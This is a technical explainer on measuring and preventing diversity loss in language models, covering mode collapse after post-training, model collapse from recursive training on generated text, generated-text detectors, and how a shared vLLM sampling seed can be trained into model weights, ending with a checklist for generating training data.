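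The main benefit of verbalized sampling seems to come from requesting several answers together, which lets the model see what it has already written. Asking for probabilities may matter less. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking for all the answers without probabilities, and measured how much of the set of possible answers each prompt covered. With up to 100 answers to simple questions, Llama 8B covered 94% with probabilities and 92% without them, while GPT-4o covered 87% with them and 93% without. When the researchers put the instruction in the system prompt, both models did slightly better with probabilities.

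A model can write a list of five different jokes and still give every user the same list. To test for this, an experimenter can request many lists in separate conversations, pick one item at random from each, and measure how varied the picks are. If the lists are all identical, the picks will contain at most five different jokes.

A different prompt can bring back much of the variety in creative tasks, so the weights still contain it, and the claim that nothing at inference can undo the loss is too strong. But prompting doesn't change the weights, so the next user who asks for one joke will probably still get the usual one.

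### A narrow default or a lost ability

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes *default collapse*, in which one perspective dominates the answers to neutral prompts, from a loss of *steerability*, in which the model can no longer adopt another perspective when told to. A model that writes only about robins when asked for a bird story shows default collapse. It has also lost steerability if it can't write about a kakapo on request.

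Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as one that favors the individual and one that favors the group. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 toward one side of each of six cultural values, then tested checkpoints throughout training on new questions. After SFT on a small part of the data, the models chose the trained side almost every time. At first they could still choose the other side when instructed to, but this ability declined as training continued. DPO and RLHF had the same two effects, which were stronger when the penalty for moving away from the base model was weaker.

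To find out why the instructions stopped working, the researchers showed a model the two options and asked which one expressed a given value. On most questions where steering failed, the model could not identify the right option either. On a smaller number, it could identify the right option but still did not choose it. Training Llama briefly on the identification task alone raised both identification and steering from near zero to over 90%, while the model mostly kept its trained default. The two kinds of prompt had similar wording, so some of the improvement in steering may reflect that similarity rather than a broader recovery.

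This one-sided training is harsher than ordinary post-training, which mixes many aims, so these results don't show how much steerability commercial models have lost. The multiple-choice format may also exaggerate the loss. Some checkpoints that no longer chose the other side could still write arguments for it, although this ability also declined with further training.

After any low variety score, the experimenter can list good answers that never appear, ask for each one explicitly, and check the quality of the results. If the model writes a good kakapo story when asked, its default is narrow, and a better prompt may be enough to restore variety. If it writes about a robin anyway, or confuses the two birds, it more likely needs further training.

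### When outputs are too varied

A base model is not necessarily the right standard. Its outputs may contain mistakes that add variety, and a person using a model to simulate a survey wants the variety of human answers, no more and no less. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this with the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match:

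C(q) = Σ_a q(a)²

The collision ratio R is the probability that two of the model's answers agree, divided by the same probability for people. If people split 60–40, two of them agree with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. If a model splits 98.3–1.7, two of its answers agree with probability 0.97, so R is about 1.9. The model is too uniform if R is above 1 and too varied if R is below 1.

The researchers show that SFT on limited data can err in either direction. For a fixed question, the expected difference between the model's and the human collision probability is

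V + ‖b‖² + 2 p·b

Here p contains the human probabilities, V is the variance of the model's probabilities across repeated training runs, and b is the model's average error for each answer. The first two terms can only increase the collision probability, but the third can be negative. Suppose people split 70–30 between two answers and the model has learned only 60–40, with no variation between runs. The error is −0.1 for the first answer and +0.1 for the second, so the second term is 0.02 and the third is −0.08. The model's collision probability is therefore 0.06 too low, meaning its answers are too varied.

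In experiments on three opinion surveys, three of four instruction-tuned models began with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, started closest to 1, but a small amount of fine-tuning on human answers made it worse, raising its ratio to 2.22 on one survey. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples, every model was within 10% of the human level on every survey.

In programming, however, the two Gemma models wrote programs that were less varied than accepted human solutions, and the two Qwen models wrote programs that were more varied. Before fine-tuning, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, and fine-tuning on human programs moved all four toward 1. All four models had already gone through post-training, so post-training does not always leave a model too uniform. The researchers did not test the base versions of the Qwen models, so post-training may not have caused their extra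 variety. Some of it may also come from incorrect programs, since the human programs had passed their tests but the models' programs only had to be valid Python.

### When there is no base checkpoint

Human answers offer a reference when the developer has not released the base model. The experimenter asks people and the model the same questions and compares collision probabilities. With a sample of m people, of whom m_a give answer a, the estimate is

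Ĉ = Σ_a m_a(m_a − 1) / (m(m − 1))

For ten people who split six to four, this gives 42/90, or 0.47. Summing the squares of the observed shares would give 0.52, because it counts each person as agreeing with themselves. Skobelev and colleagues used only groups with at least 60 respondents. Exact matches are rare in longer texts, so the average similarity of two answers can replace the matching probability. Some prompts need no human sample. If the task is to pick one of the 50 US states at random, each state should come up 2% of the time.

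The other tests in this section change only the prompt or its format, so most of them also work without a base checkpoint.

| Test with the assistant alone | What an improvement would suggest |
|---|---|
| Remove the chat template, if the software allows it | The template triggers a narrower way of answering |
| Ask for several answers in separate conversations and pick one from each | The model can produce other answers but seldom gives them first |
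| Ask explicitly for an answer that never appears | The model has a narrow default and has kept the ability |
| Raise the temperature slightly and filter by quality | Other good answers still have a usable probability |

None of these results can show that post-training is the cause. A model might favor robins because its pretraining text mentioned them most often, or because some of that text came from other assistants with the same habit. Finding that another developer's base model gives more varied answers doesn't isolate the effect of post-training either, because the two models also differ in pretraining. An older version of the same assistant, if still available, is a better comparison, but only when the provider states that both versions come from the same base model.

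## Testing for collapse from training on generated data

If a base model already gives narrow answers, the cause came before post-training, so the next thing to check is the pretraining text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. A developer who collects web text today therefore trains partly on the output of earlier models. Whether this damages the new model depends on the kind of generated text and how much human text remains.

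### How errors build up

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, attribute collapse to three kinds of error:

- *Statistical error* arises because a training set is a finite sample, which may leave out rare things by chance. It vanishes as the sample grows.
- *Expressivity error* arises because the model can't represent the data exactly. A single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, for example, puts too much probability in the gap between them.
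- *Approximation error* arises because the training procedure misses the best fit that the model could represent, even with unlimited data.

The next model treats its predecessor's output as the truth, so it learns these errors and adds its own.

Statistical error is the easiest to calculate. Suppose a fact makes up one in 1,000 items, and each generation trains on 1,000 items drawn from the previous model. The chance that a training set lacks the fact is (1 − 0.001)^1000, or about 0.37. A model that estimates probabilities only from counts in that set then gives the fact a probability of zero, so it can't appear in any later training set unless someone adds fresh data. A neural network may still give the fact a small probability, but the new training set contains no examples of it.

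Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, extend this to many generations. If an item occurs λ times in the original data, its chance of surviving k generations is at least

1 − exp(−λ g_k), where g_1 = 1 and g_{k+1} = 1 − exp(−g_k)

| Occurrences in the original data | Survives 1 generation | Survives 10 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 16% |
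| 10 | over 99.9% | 82% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The time it takes to forget an item is roughly proportional to how often it occurred at the start. Frequent words would therefore last a very long time if sampling were the only source of error.

Variety can shrink in the same way. In a chain of bell curves, each generation draws n values from the previous curve and calculates a new mean and variance from them. This multiplies the variance by a random factor, χ²/(n − 1), where χ² has n − 1 degrees of freedom. The factor averages 1, so the variance averaged over many chains doesn't change. But the factors multiply, so a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves 99% of the original variance. The average logarithm of the factor is about −1/(n − 1), so in a typical chain the variance shrinks by about that fraction per generation. With 100 values, it loses about 1% per generation and 64%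 over 100 generations. With a million values, the same loss would take about a million generations.

Averages across chains can be misleading. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, prove that the average squared error of the variance grows without limit even though the variance of almost every chain approaches zero. A few chains with enormous variances cause the growth. They also show that larger samples can keep errors bounded. If the sample used to estimate a mean doubles each generation, the squared error never exceeds twice its initial value.

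### The OPT-125M experiment

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a language model, Meta's OPT-125M, which has 125 million weights. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Given each 64-token block of the collection, the model then generated the next 64 tokens using beam search, which favors probable text. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated this for several generations. They ran the whole experiment five times.

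Fine-tuning on the human articles lowered the model's perplexity on this kind of text from 115 to 34. For later generations, the paper reports a loss of performance "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which can be read two ways. If perplexity rose from 20 to 28, the increase was 40%. That is within the 12.5% to 50% that Schaeffer and colleagues read from a graph in the paper's 2023 version, but it conflicts with the starting value of 34. If perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points from 34, the increase was 59% to 82%. The models clearly got worse at predicting human text, but the size of the loss is uncertain.

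In a second version, every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original human text, and performance declined only slightly. These models trained for ten epochs (passes through the data) instead of five, so the human text may not explain the whole difference.

The researchers also had the first model, trained on human text, score the sequences that later generations wrote. Later generations produced more sequences with low perplexity, which were very predictable to the first model, but also a growing tail of sequences that it would almost never have written. Average perplexity could stay the same while both ends of the distribution grew, so an experimenter should look at the whole histogram. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the initial model wrote about architecture, the fifth generation listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of various colors.

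### Adding generated text instead of replacing human text

In the main OPT-125M experiment, generated text replaced all the human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with *accumulation*, in which each generation trains on the original data plus everything earlier models generated. The researchers trained models with 9 to 125 million weights from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Replacement raised the loss on the original kind of story with each generation, while accumulation kept it level or lowered it.

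Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers added a control in which the training set grew just as fast but contained only generated text. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so the original stories were part of what protected the models trained on accumulated data.

A simple linear model shows why. The *i*-th generation adds a constant amount of error under replacement, an amount proportional to 1/*i* in the control, and an amount proportional to 1/*i*² under accumulation. Over 100 generations, the terms 1, 1/*i* and 1/*i*² add up to 100, about 5.2 and about 1.6, respectively. As the number of generations grows, only the last sum approaches a limit, which is π²/6, or about 1.64.

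A bounded error can still be harmful. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image generators on photographs of faces, accumulation slowed but did not stop the rise in error, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) adds that accumulation can't make a model better from one generation to the next. TinyStories is also an odd stand-in for human text, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated it.

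### Results with realistic mixtures

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) proved for regression that when as little as 1% of the training set is generated data, training can reach a point where adding more data no longer improves the model. They also tested the theory on small networks.

Large pretraining experiments have not shown such a general effect. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on as many as 200 billion tokens. When a third of the data was web text that another model had rephrased, training reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with ordinary web text alone. The best share of rephrased text was about 30%. Training only on generated textbooks led to a notably higher loss than training on web text, and even a mixture with 67% textbooks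 did worse than web text alone.

These results cover a single generation, so they don't show what repeated training would do. The ordinary web text was also unfiltered, so some of the benefit may have come from cleaning it up.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found that the best share of generated text was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion weights and 25% for one with 6 billion, both with a budget of about a trillion tokens. The larger model was not tested above 25%, so its best share might be higher. Kang and colleagues instead found that larger models tolerate less generated text. The two studies generated their text differently and used different token budgets, so neither trend is a safe general rule.

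In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026), mixtures of human and generated text beat generated text alone for every generation prompt tested. But a model can do well without any raw human text. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on text that other models generated from about 58,700 Wikipedia articles. The version with 600 million weights scored only 0.7 points below Qwen3-0.6B on open-ended tasks, although Qwen had trained on far more tokens. It did much worse on tests of broad web knowledge, such as ARC-Challenge. Because the human articles supplied the facts, this training was very different from training a model on its own unaided output.

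Smaller experiments show that the quality and order of the data matter. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) mixed Wikipedia text with the output of DistilGPT-2, a small, weak model. With 30%, 60% or 90% generated text, loss stayed higher than with human text alone, but finishing the training on human text narrowed the gap. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), a model with 125 million weights was repeatedly trained on its own output. It collapsed without human text but remained stable when every round included a modest amount.

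Some published limits on the share of generated data in training deserve little weight. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (Du, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuned models are stable with up to 20% generated data and get worse beyond 30%. It also reports that calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, declines two to three generations before accuracy does, but the experiments ran for at most three generations.

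The share of generated text therefore can't show whether a model has collapsed. The test has to measure the model itself.

### Scoring common and rare content separately

The most direct test is to measure the model's loss, using teacher forcing, on human text it has not trained on. Schaeffer and colleagues call the average loss on rare data *tail risk*. Tail risk must be scored separately because the overall average can improve while rare content disappears.

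Suppose model A was trained partly on generated text and model B only on human text. Rare content makes up 5% of the tokens in the test text.

| | Model B | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on common content | 2.50 | 2.45 |
| Loss on rare content | 6.00 | 6.80 |
| Average loss | 2.675 | 2.668 |

Model A has the slightly better average, but it gives a typical rare token less than half the probability that B does, because exp(−0.8) is 0.45. A simple measure of this damage is

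G = (R_A − R_B) − (C_A − C_B)

where R is the loss on rare content and C the loss on common content. Here G is 0.80 + 0.05, or 0.85. A value near zero would mean that A differs from B by the same amount on both kinds of content, which suggests a general difference in quality.

The experimenter should define "rare" by counting words or facts in a fixed human collection from before 2022, when there was little generated text on the web. Counts from the suspect training data would hide a loss, because anything missing from the data would also be missing from the test. Rare words and rare facts need separate tests, because a model might predict the word "kakapo" well after "the flightless" but no longer answer correctly when asked where the bird lives.

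*LongTail-Swap* (2025) provides a ready-made test of how well models handle the grammar and meaning of rare words. Scores fall sharply from frequent to rare words, and they vary much more between model designs on the rare ones. A somewhat low score on rare words is therefore normal, and it suggests collapse only if a closely matched model scores higher.

### Comparing siblings and generations

That matched model, called a *sibling*, has the same design, tokenizer, number of training tokens and training schedule, but is trained on human text. *It's All Training* includes such a comparison, between a model trained on generated text and two others with the same 600-million-weight design, one trained on Wikipedia and one on educational documents. The model trained on generated text led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests, even after the other two had extra training to teach them the answer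 format.

The generated collection was full of questions, answers and worked reasoning, which the human collections mostly lacked. Topic and format therefore changed along with the origin of the text, so this result does not show that generated text is better in itself. Kang and colleagues' comparison of web text with rephrased web text is closer to a single-factor test. Neither study reports a separate loss for rare content, the measurement most relevant to collapse. Measuring it would also take several siblings with different random seeds, because any test set has few rare tokens and their scores are noisy.

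A trend across several generations of training is stronger evidence than one comparison. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B on generated text for ten generations. Each generation started from the original base model, so damage could pass from one generation to the next only through the data. As expected, rare forms disappeared before common ones.

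Two points are not enough because a measure can rise before it falls. One of their measures, how consistently sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, rose to 0.47 by the third generation of unfiltered training and then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. An experimenter who stopped at the third generation would have reported an improvement.

The test texts, the prompts, the sampler and the model that scores the outputs must stay the same throughout. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) tracks the average entropy of a model's predictions on a fixed set of inputs, which falls as the model becomes more certain. It also tracks *rare-token mass*, the share of output tokens from the rarest tenth of token types in the training data. Nonsense can raise this share, so a stable value is reassuring only if the text still makes sense.

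### Why one checkpoint is rarely enough

Model collapse is a change from an earlier or hypothetical healthier state, and a single checkpoint of unknown history gives no baseline for measuring that change. Poor knowledge of rare content can also come from a small model, too little training, strict data filtering, compressed weights or *catastrophic forgetting*, in which training on new tasks overwrites earlier knowledge. Xie and Hu distinguish catastrophic forgetting from collapse, and it can happen even if people wrote all the new data.

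A single checkpoint can still provide evidence against collapse. If it predicts rare human text as well as other models of its size, severe loss of rare content is unlikely.

Mode collapse is the easiest fault to confuse with model collapse, because both reduce variety and both persist in new conversations.

| Test | Typical of mode collapse | Typical of model collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Run the base checkpoint | Its answers are varied | It already shows the damage |
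| Compare answers to one prompt | They are alike but usually good | They may be alike, or varied and wrong |
| Ask explicitly for something rare | The model can often produce it | The model often gets it wrong |
| Compare the base checkpoint with a sibling on rare human text | Little difference | A higher loss, especially on rare content |

The table assumes that the generated text entered during pretraining. If it entered during SFT, the base checkpoint is sound in both cases and the two categories overlap, because a model that learns from a narrow teacher loses variety through both post-training and generated text. Naming the stage and the data is then more useful than arguing over the label.

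A repeated answer can also come from specific documents. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) examines why language models keep writing stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias and traces the pattern to training data, a source that the outputs alone could not have revealed.

### Looking for generated text in the training data

The best evidence about a training collection is a record of each document's source, the date it was collected, and the model that generated it, if any. Without such records, developers can use detectors of generated text, but these are much less accurate on web pages than on benchmarks.

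In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, classified 200 human texts and 200 generated texts without error. Visokay and colleagues used an open version of Pangram on millions of web pages, with a threshold that gave 1% false positives on benchmark texts. On pages from before 2022, almost all written by people, this version wrongly flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. It detected about 72% of fully generated texts in English and 36% in other languages.

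Suppose 10% of 10,000 English pages are generated. The open detector would correctly flag 720 of them and wrongly flag 405 human pages, so 36% of its flags would be false. If the error rates are known, the experimenter can still estimate the true share:

share = (flagged − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

In this example, the corrected estimate is (0.1125 − 0.045)/(0.72 − 0.045), or 10%. This estimate applies to the whole collection and cannot identify which pages are generated. Using a better detector helps more than correcting the estimate. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022, but it charges by the word, so running it on a whole training set is expensive.

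Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, score whole collections instead of single pages. Their program measures the variety of the vocabulary, how quickly the frequencies of word sequences fall from common to rare, and how much three small language models disagree about the text's predictability. It then calculates how far these three values are from those of known human text:

s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

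Here f contains the three values, μ their averages in human text, and Σ their variances and correlations. If the values were uncorrelated and lay 2, 1 and 2 standard deviations from their averages, s would be 3.

In tests with only 12 generated and 12 human documents each, a generated document scored higher than a human one 81% to 97% of the time, depending on the generator. With the simplest calibration, a threshold meant to give 5% false positives wrongly flagged 21% of encyclopedic, legal and clinical samples. When the researchers set the threshold on a separate set of clean documents, the false positive rate was 4% to 7% in each of the six domains. But most of these "human" samples came from templates, so rates on real documents could differ.

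SynthSentry has also never been tested on text from repeated generations, so a high score can't show whether text came from a collapsed model or a healthy one. Researchers disagree about how collapse changes the word-frequency curve. Myakala and colleagues expect the loss of rare material to make the curve steeper, while Guo and colleagues expect it to make the curve flatter.

Deleting everything a detector flags can cause the loss that the deletion was meant to prevent. When Myakala and colleagues removed the highest-scoring 75% of a small collection, they also deleted two or three of the eight facts the model was supposed to learn. On the web pages Visokay and colleagues studied, deleting every page the open detector flagged would remove more than a quarter of the human-written bilingual pages.

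## When a decoding fault is trained into the weights

When a developer trains a new model on an earlier model's output, the new model can learn the distortions the sampler introduced. A different sampler setting would have removed the fault from the earlier model's output, but once the new model learns it, the fault is in its weights.

Liu and Han traced one such fault to a single line of code that reused the same random seed. In each generation of their experiment, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs, and a filter removed very short and very repetitive texts. They then trained a fresh copy of the base weights on 2,100 of the remaining texts, so only text carried over between generations. At the start, 98% of the 4-grams in StableLM-2-1.6B's outputs were distinct. This share fell to 15% within three generations when the script used seed 42 every time, but ended at 95%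 when the seed changed each generation.

### How one seed gives every request the same draws

To pick a token, vLLM draws a random number q_v for every token v in the vocabulary, from an exponential distribution with an average of 1. It then chooses the token with the largest value of

p_v / q_v

where p_v is the token's probability. In the earlier example, "sofa" has a probability of 0.50 and "floor" has 0.25. If their draws are 1.2 and 0.3, the ratios are 0.42 and 0.83, so "floor" beats "sofa". Over many draws, each token still wins with exactly its own probability. To see why, think of q_v/p_v as a waiting time. "Sofa" arrives after 2 units of time on average and "floor" after 4, so "sofa" arrives first twice as often. A comment in vLLM's *topk topp sampler*, the source file for this step, explains that the method does not require the main processor and the GPU to synchronize.

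A *seed* determines the sequence of random numbers that a program draws. vLLM gives every request with a seed its own random-number generator. If a script uses one seed for a whole batch, the generators all start in the same state, so the tenth token of every reply, for example, uses the same draws, whatever the prompt. Requests without a seed get different draws.

Shared draws favor particular tokens at particular positions. If a token has probability p and its draw is x, its chance of winning is

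w = exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

Suppose a token has a probability of 0.05 in every request and gets an unusually low draw of 0.051. Then w is 0.38, so the token is likely to appear at that position in about 38% of replies instead of 5%. In StableLM-2-1.6B's outputs before any training, the word "in" appeared at one position in 262 of 800 texts, compared with about 5 expected from its frequency at other positions.

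When requests in a batch share a random seed, each reply on its own is still a correct random sample, so testing one request at a time against a reference program cannot reveal the fault. Comparing replies to different prompts can reveal it. In five models, 6% to 9% of the first outputs began with the same three words as another output when the batch shared a seed, compared with at most 0.3% when each request had its own seed.

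### Sharing the draws and repeating them

Using seed 42 throughout gives all requests in a batch the same random draws and repeats those draws in the next generation. To separate the two effects, Liu and Han compared four ways of setting the seeds. The table gives the fraction of distinct 4-grams for StableLM-2-1.6B at the start and after three generations.

| | Same seeds in every generation | New seeds in every generation |
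|---|---|---|
| One seed for the whole batch | 0.981 → 0.152 | 0.981 → 0.955 |
| A separate seed for each request | 0.999 → 0.998 | 0.999 → 0.999 |

The large loss occurred only when draws were both shared and repeated. StableLM-3B showed the same pattern, with the fraction falling to 0.051 under shared and repeated draws and staying at 0.981 or above otherwise. In seven of the eight models, shared and repeated draws lowered the fraction to between 0.045 and 0.38, while separate, changing seeds kept it at 0.98 or higher. The eighth, SmolLM2-1.7B, lost little in either case.

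Liu and Han explain the interaction as a feedback loop. Training raises the probability of the tokens that won, and if the same draws return, those tokens win by more. A simple equation describes this:

new p = p + η(w − p)

Here η is the fraction of the gap between p and w that training closes. With η = 0.5, the token from the example develops as follows if its low draw returns each time:

| Generation | Token's probability | Expected share of replies with the token |
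|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 38% |
| 1 | 21% | 83% |
| 2 | 52% | 95% |
| 3 | 74% | 98% |

With a new draw in each generation, w would equal p on average, so nothing would push the probability steadily upward.

Real phrases became more common in the same way. "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of StableLM-2-1.6B's 800 outputs at the start, then in 16, then in 577, and finally in all 800. The phrase came from the random draws used in sampling, since no prompt contained it and neither did any of the initial outputs generated with separate seeds.

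The equation simplifies the actual training, which restarts from the base weights each time. If η is the same for every model, the equation also wrongly predicts which models lose the most diversity. It predicts that models whose initial outputs shared the most openings will keep less of their diversity, but across 13 models, they tended to keep more.

Changing the shared seed in every generation slows the loop but doesn't fully prevent it. By the eighth generation, one phrase appeared in 15% of StableLM-3B's outputs and another in 30% of Minitron-4B's.

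### Dividing the damage between the sampler and the weights

To find out how much of the damage was in the weights, Liu and Han applied the single-factor test in both directions. They took the third-generation StableLM-2-1.6B weights from two runs, one with shared and repeated draws and one with separate seeds. They generated text from each set of weights with both kinds of seed and measured its perplexity with GPT-2-large.

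| Weights trained with | Text generated with | Distinct 4-grams | Outputs with the dominant phrase | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, repeated seed | Shared seed | 0.153 | 100% | 3,193 |
| Shared, repeated seed | Separate seeds | 0.822 | 46% | 842 |
| Separate seeds | Shared seed | 0.969 | 0% | 133 |
| Separate seeds | Separate seeds | 0.998 | 0% | 128 |

Giving each request its own seed restored most of the damaged model's diversity, but the dominant phrase still appeared in 46% of its outputs, even without the random draws that had created it. The paper's text describes the phrase as opening these outputs, but the table counts outputs that contain it anywhere, and it usually appears about 75 words in.

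The total loss of distinct 4-grams is 0.998 − 0.153, or 0.845. Changing only the seeds removes 79% of it, and changing only the weights removes 97%. The damaged weights alone therefore account for 21% of the loss, and the shared seed alone for 3%. The other 76% occurs only when the damaged weights are combined with the seed that influenced their training, which is why the first two percentages add up to more than 100%.

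The division of harm also depends on the measure. If you use log perplexity instead of distinct 4-grams, the damaged weights alone account for 59% of the harm. An engineer who looked only at phrase counts might change the seeds and think the problem was nearly solved, even though the text was still far less coherent than the healthy model's. These figures come from one model at one generation, so the division may differ in other cases.

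Another experiment shows the fault moving from the sampler into the model. Liu and Han gave 30% of StableLM-3B's requests a shared, repeated seed and the rest their own seeds. One phrase, "Committee will interview three", spread as follows:

| Generation | Outputs with the shared seed | Outputs with their own seeds | All text used to train the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 1% |
| 2 | 24% | 0% | 7% |
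| 3 | 79% | 2% | 26% |
| 4 | 97% | 16% | 40% |
| 5 | 98% | 28% | 49% |

The phrase first became common where the random draws made it more likely. Once it made up much of the training text, the model began to write it in response to requests that had never used the shared seed.

### Limits of the seed study

Seeds do not explain all the damage in the study. Granite-3.3-2B and two Qwen models became incoherent even with a separate seed for every request, while their 4-gram scores stayed high. Liu and Han did not test whether the prompts or the training recipe caused this. In the other five models, only a slow drift remained with separate seeds, with perplexity rising by 33% to about 100% over three generations.

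The study used one source of prompts and one training recipe. Its models had 1 to 4 billion weights, so larger models may react differently. A second seed gave the same contrast in three models.

The effect also disappeared at a temperature of 0.7, where the two StableLM models lost about the same amount of diversity over six generations whether or not they shared and repeated their draws. Liu and Han suggest that a lower temperature leaves fewer tokens with moderate probabilities, which are the ones a lucky draw can make dominant.

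But low temperature reduced diversity even with separate seeds. StableLM-2-1.6B's fraction of distinct 4-grams fell from 0.991 to 0.916 over the six generations at 0.7, but stayed at 0.999 through the five generations tested at 1.0. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* (Benati, Londei and colleagues, 2026) explains this kind of loss as repeated sharpening. Low-temperature sampling makes the more probable tokens even more probable, a model that perfectly learns the resulting text adopts the sharpened probabilities, and sampling then sharpens them again. At a temperature of 0.7, a 60–40 choice between two tokens becomes 64–36 after one generation and 92–8 after five.

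This example assumes that new text replaces the old, but Benati and colleagues found harm even when the data accumulated. They repeatedly trained a small LSTM, an older type of network, on novels and its own output. Its loss on other books rose by 0.0087 per generation at a temperature of 0.7 and by 0.0001 at 1.0. The protection that Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in accumulating data may therefore depend on the temperature. Benati and colleagues tested the LSTM at only these two temperatures, so it is unclear how far below 1 the harm begins.

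### Beam search in the OPT-125M experiment

In the best-known language-model experiment on collapse, Shumailov and colleagues generated all their training text with five-way beam search. At each step, this method extends five partial texts with possible next tokens and keeps the five most probable results. It makes no random draws, so it cannot have the seed fault, but it got stuck in a repetition loop in an example from *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), developers of conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned it. The experiment therefore poorly represents the generated text that now reaches the web.

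Shumailov and colleagues noticed many repeated phrases in their generated data. To check whether these had caused the collapse, they reran the experiment with a repetition penalty of 2.0. The models performed even worse, with perplexity doubling, so they concluded that repetition was not the cause.

The check shows that discouraging repeats was not enough to prevent collapse. However, it replaced one distortion with another, because the penalty forced the models to choose less probable continuations. In Hollows's tests, a much weaker penalty of 1.3 ruined most of the JSON. A better control would generate the data by sampling at temperature 1 with no truncation or penalty, but the paper reports no such run.

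Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, made this comparison with two other small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They fine-tuned the models on the same Wikipedia collection, and each generation trained on the previous one's continuations. The table gives perplexity on human text. *Top-k* keeps only the k most probable tokens.

| How the researchers generated the training text | GPT-2 after nine generations | SmolLM2 after nine generations |
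|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 82.7 | 90.2 |
| Five-way beam search | 78.1 | 88.9 |
| Plain sampling | 58.6 | 14.8 |
| Top-p at 0.95 | 49.0 | 21.8 |
| Top-k with k = 50 | 48.4 | 19.0 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 44.6 | 23.7 |

Before the first round of training on generated text, perplexity was about 29 for GPT-2 and 13 for SmolLM2. Switching from beam search to plain sampling removed 95% of the rise in SmolLM2's log-perplexity but only 29% of the rise in GPT-2's, so most of GPT-2's decline came from something other than decoding.

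Beam search produced text with little diversity even before any recursive training. On a diversity score that gives human writing 89, its text scored 17 for GPT-2 and 7 for SmolLM2, while text from plain sampling scored 95 and 91. Li and colleagues found that repetitive training text produces repetitive models, so it is unsurprising that later generations did badly.

No method was best on every measure. A temperature of 0.9 gave GPT-2 its lowest perplexity, but the diversity score of its text fell from 88 to 25, as expected from repeated sharpening. With plain sampling, the score rose to nearly 100, but the text no longer resembled human writing.

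Much of OPT-125M's decline might remain under plain sampling, but this is a guess based on one model of similar size, GPT-2. The researchers' code is public (*Public code for Model Collapse*, 2024), so anyone could replace beam search with plain sampling and repeat the experiment.

Decoding may have affected other published results too. Liu and Han examined a study in which Kazdan and colleagues repeatedly trained Gemma-2-27B on its own text. The study's script sent 64 identical empty prompts at a time and requested 64 outputs for each, all with one seed. When Liu and Han ran the same call on a small stand-in model, the 4,096 outputs contained only 64 different texts. In one of the study's released datasets, 9,555 of the 12,531 texts belonged to groups of 54 to 60 identical texts. Liu and Han did not test how much these copies affected the study's conclusions.

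Decoding can therefore account for a large share of a reported collapse, but the share varies between experiments. To measure it, researchers need to repeat the whole chain with plain sampling and separate seeds. Regenerating text from the last model is not enough, because its weights may already contain the fault.

### A checklist for generating training data

- Give every request its own seed, calculated from the run, the generation and the request number. Liu and Han multiply the run's seed by 1,000,000, add 100,000 times the generation, and add the request number. Request 17 in generation 3 of run 42 gets the seed 42,300,017, so the results stay repeatable without shared draws.
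- Check what happens when one request asks for several outputs. vLLM gives each output a different seed, but Liu and Han report that SGLang uses a single seed for all of them in its deterministic mode. SGLang accepts a seed for each request, according to LMSYS, so separate requests avoid the problem.
- Do not rely on a missing seed to make two runs independent. In its newer engine, vLLM sets the overall seed to 0 by default, so a restarted run can repeat the earlier one.
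- For open-ended text, avoid greedy decoding and beam search, and measure diversity after every generation if the temperature is below 1. This also applies to SFT examples from a teacher model, because narrow decoding can make them less varied than the teacher itself.
- Generate a small pilot batch with separate seeds and another with the production settings. If far more outputs in the production batch begin with the same three words, look for shared draws.
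- Search for copies and repeated phrases across the whole collection. Liu and Han's filter judged each text separately, and it still found enough acceptable texts in every generation of the collapsed runs they checked.
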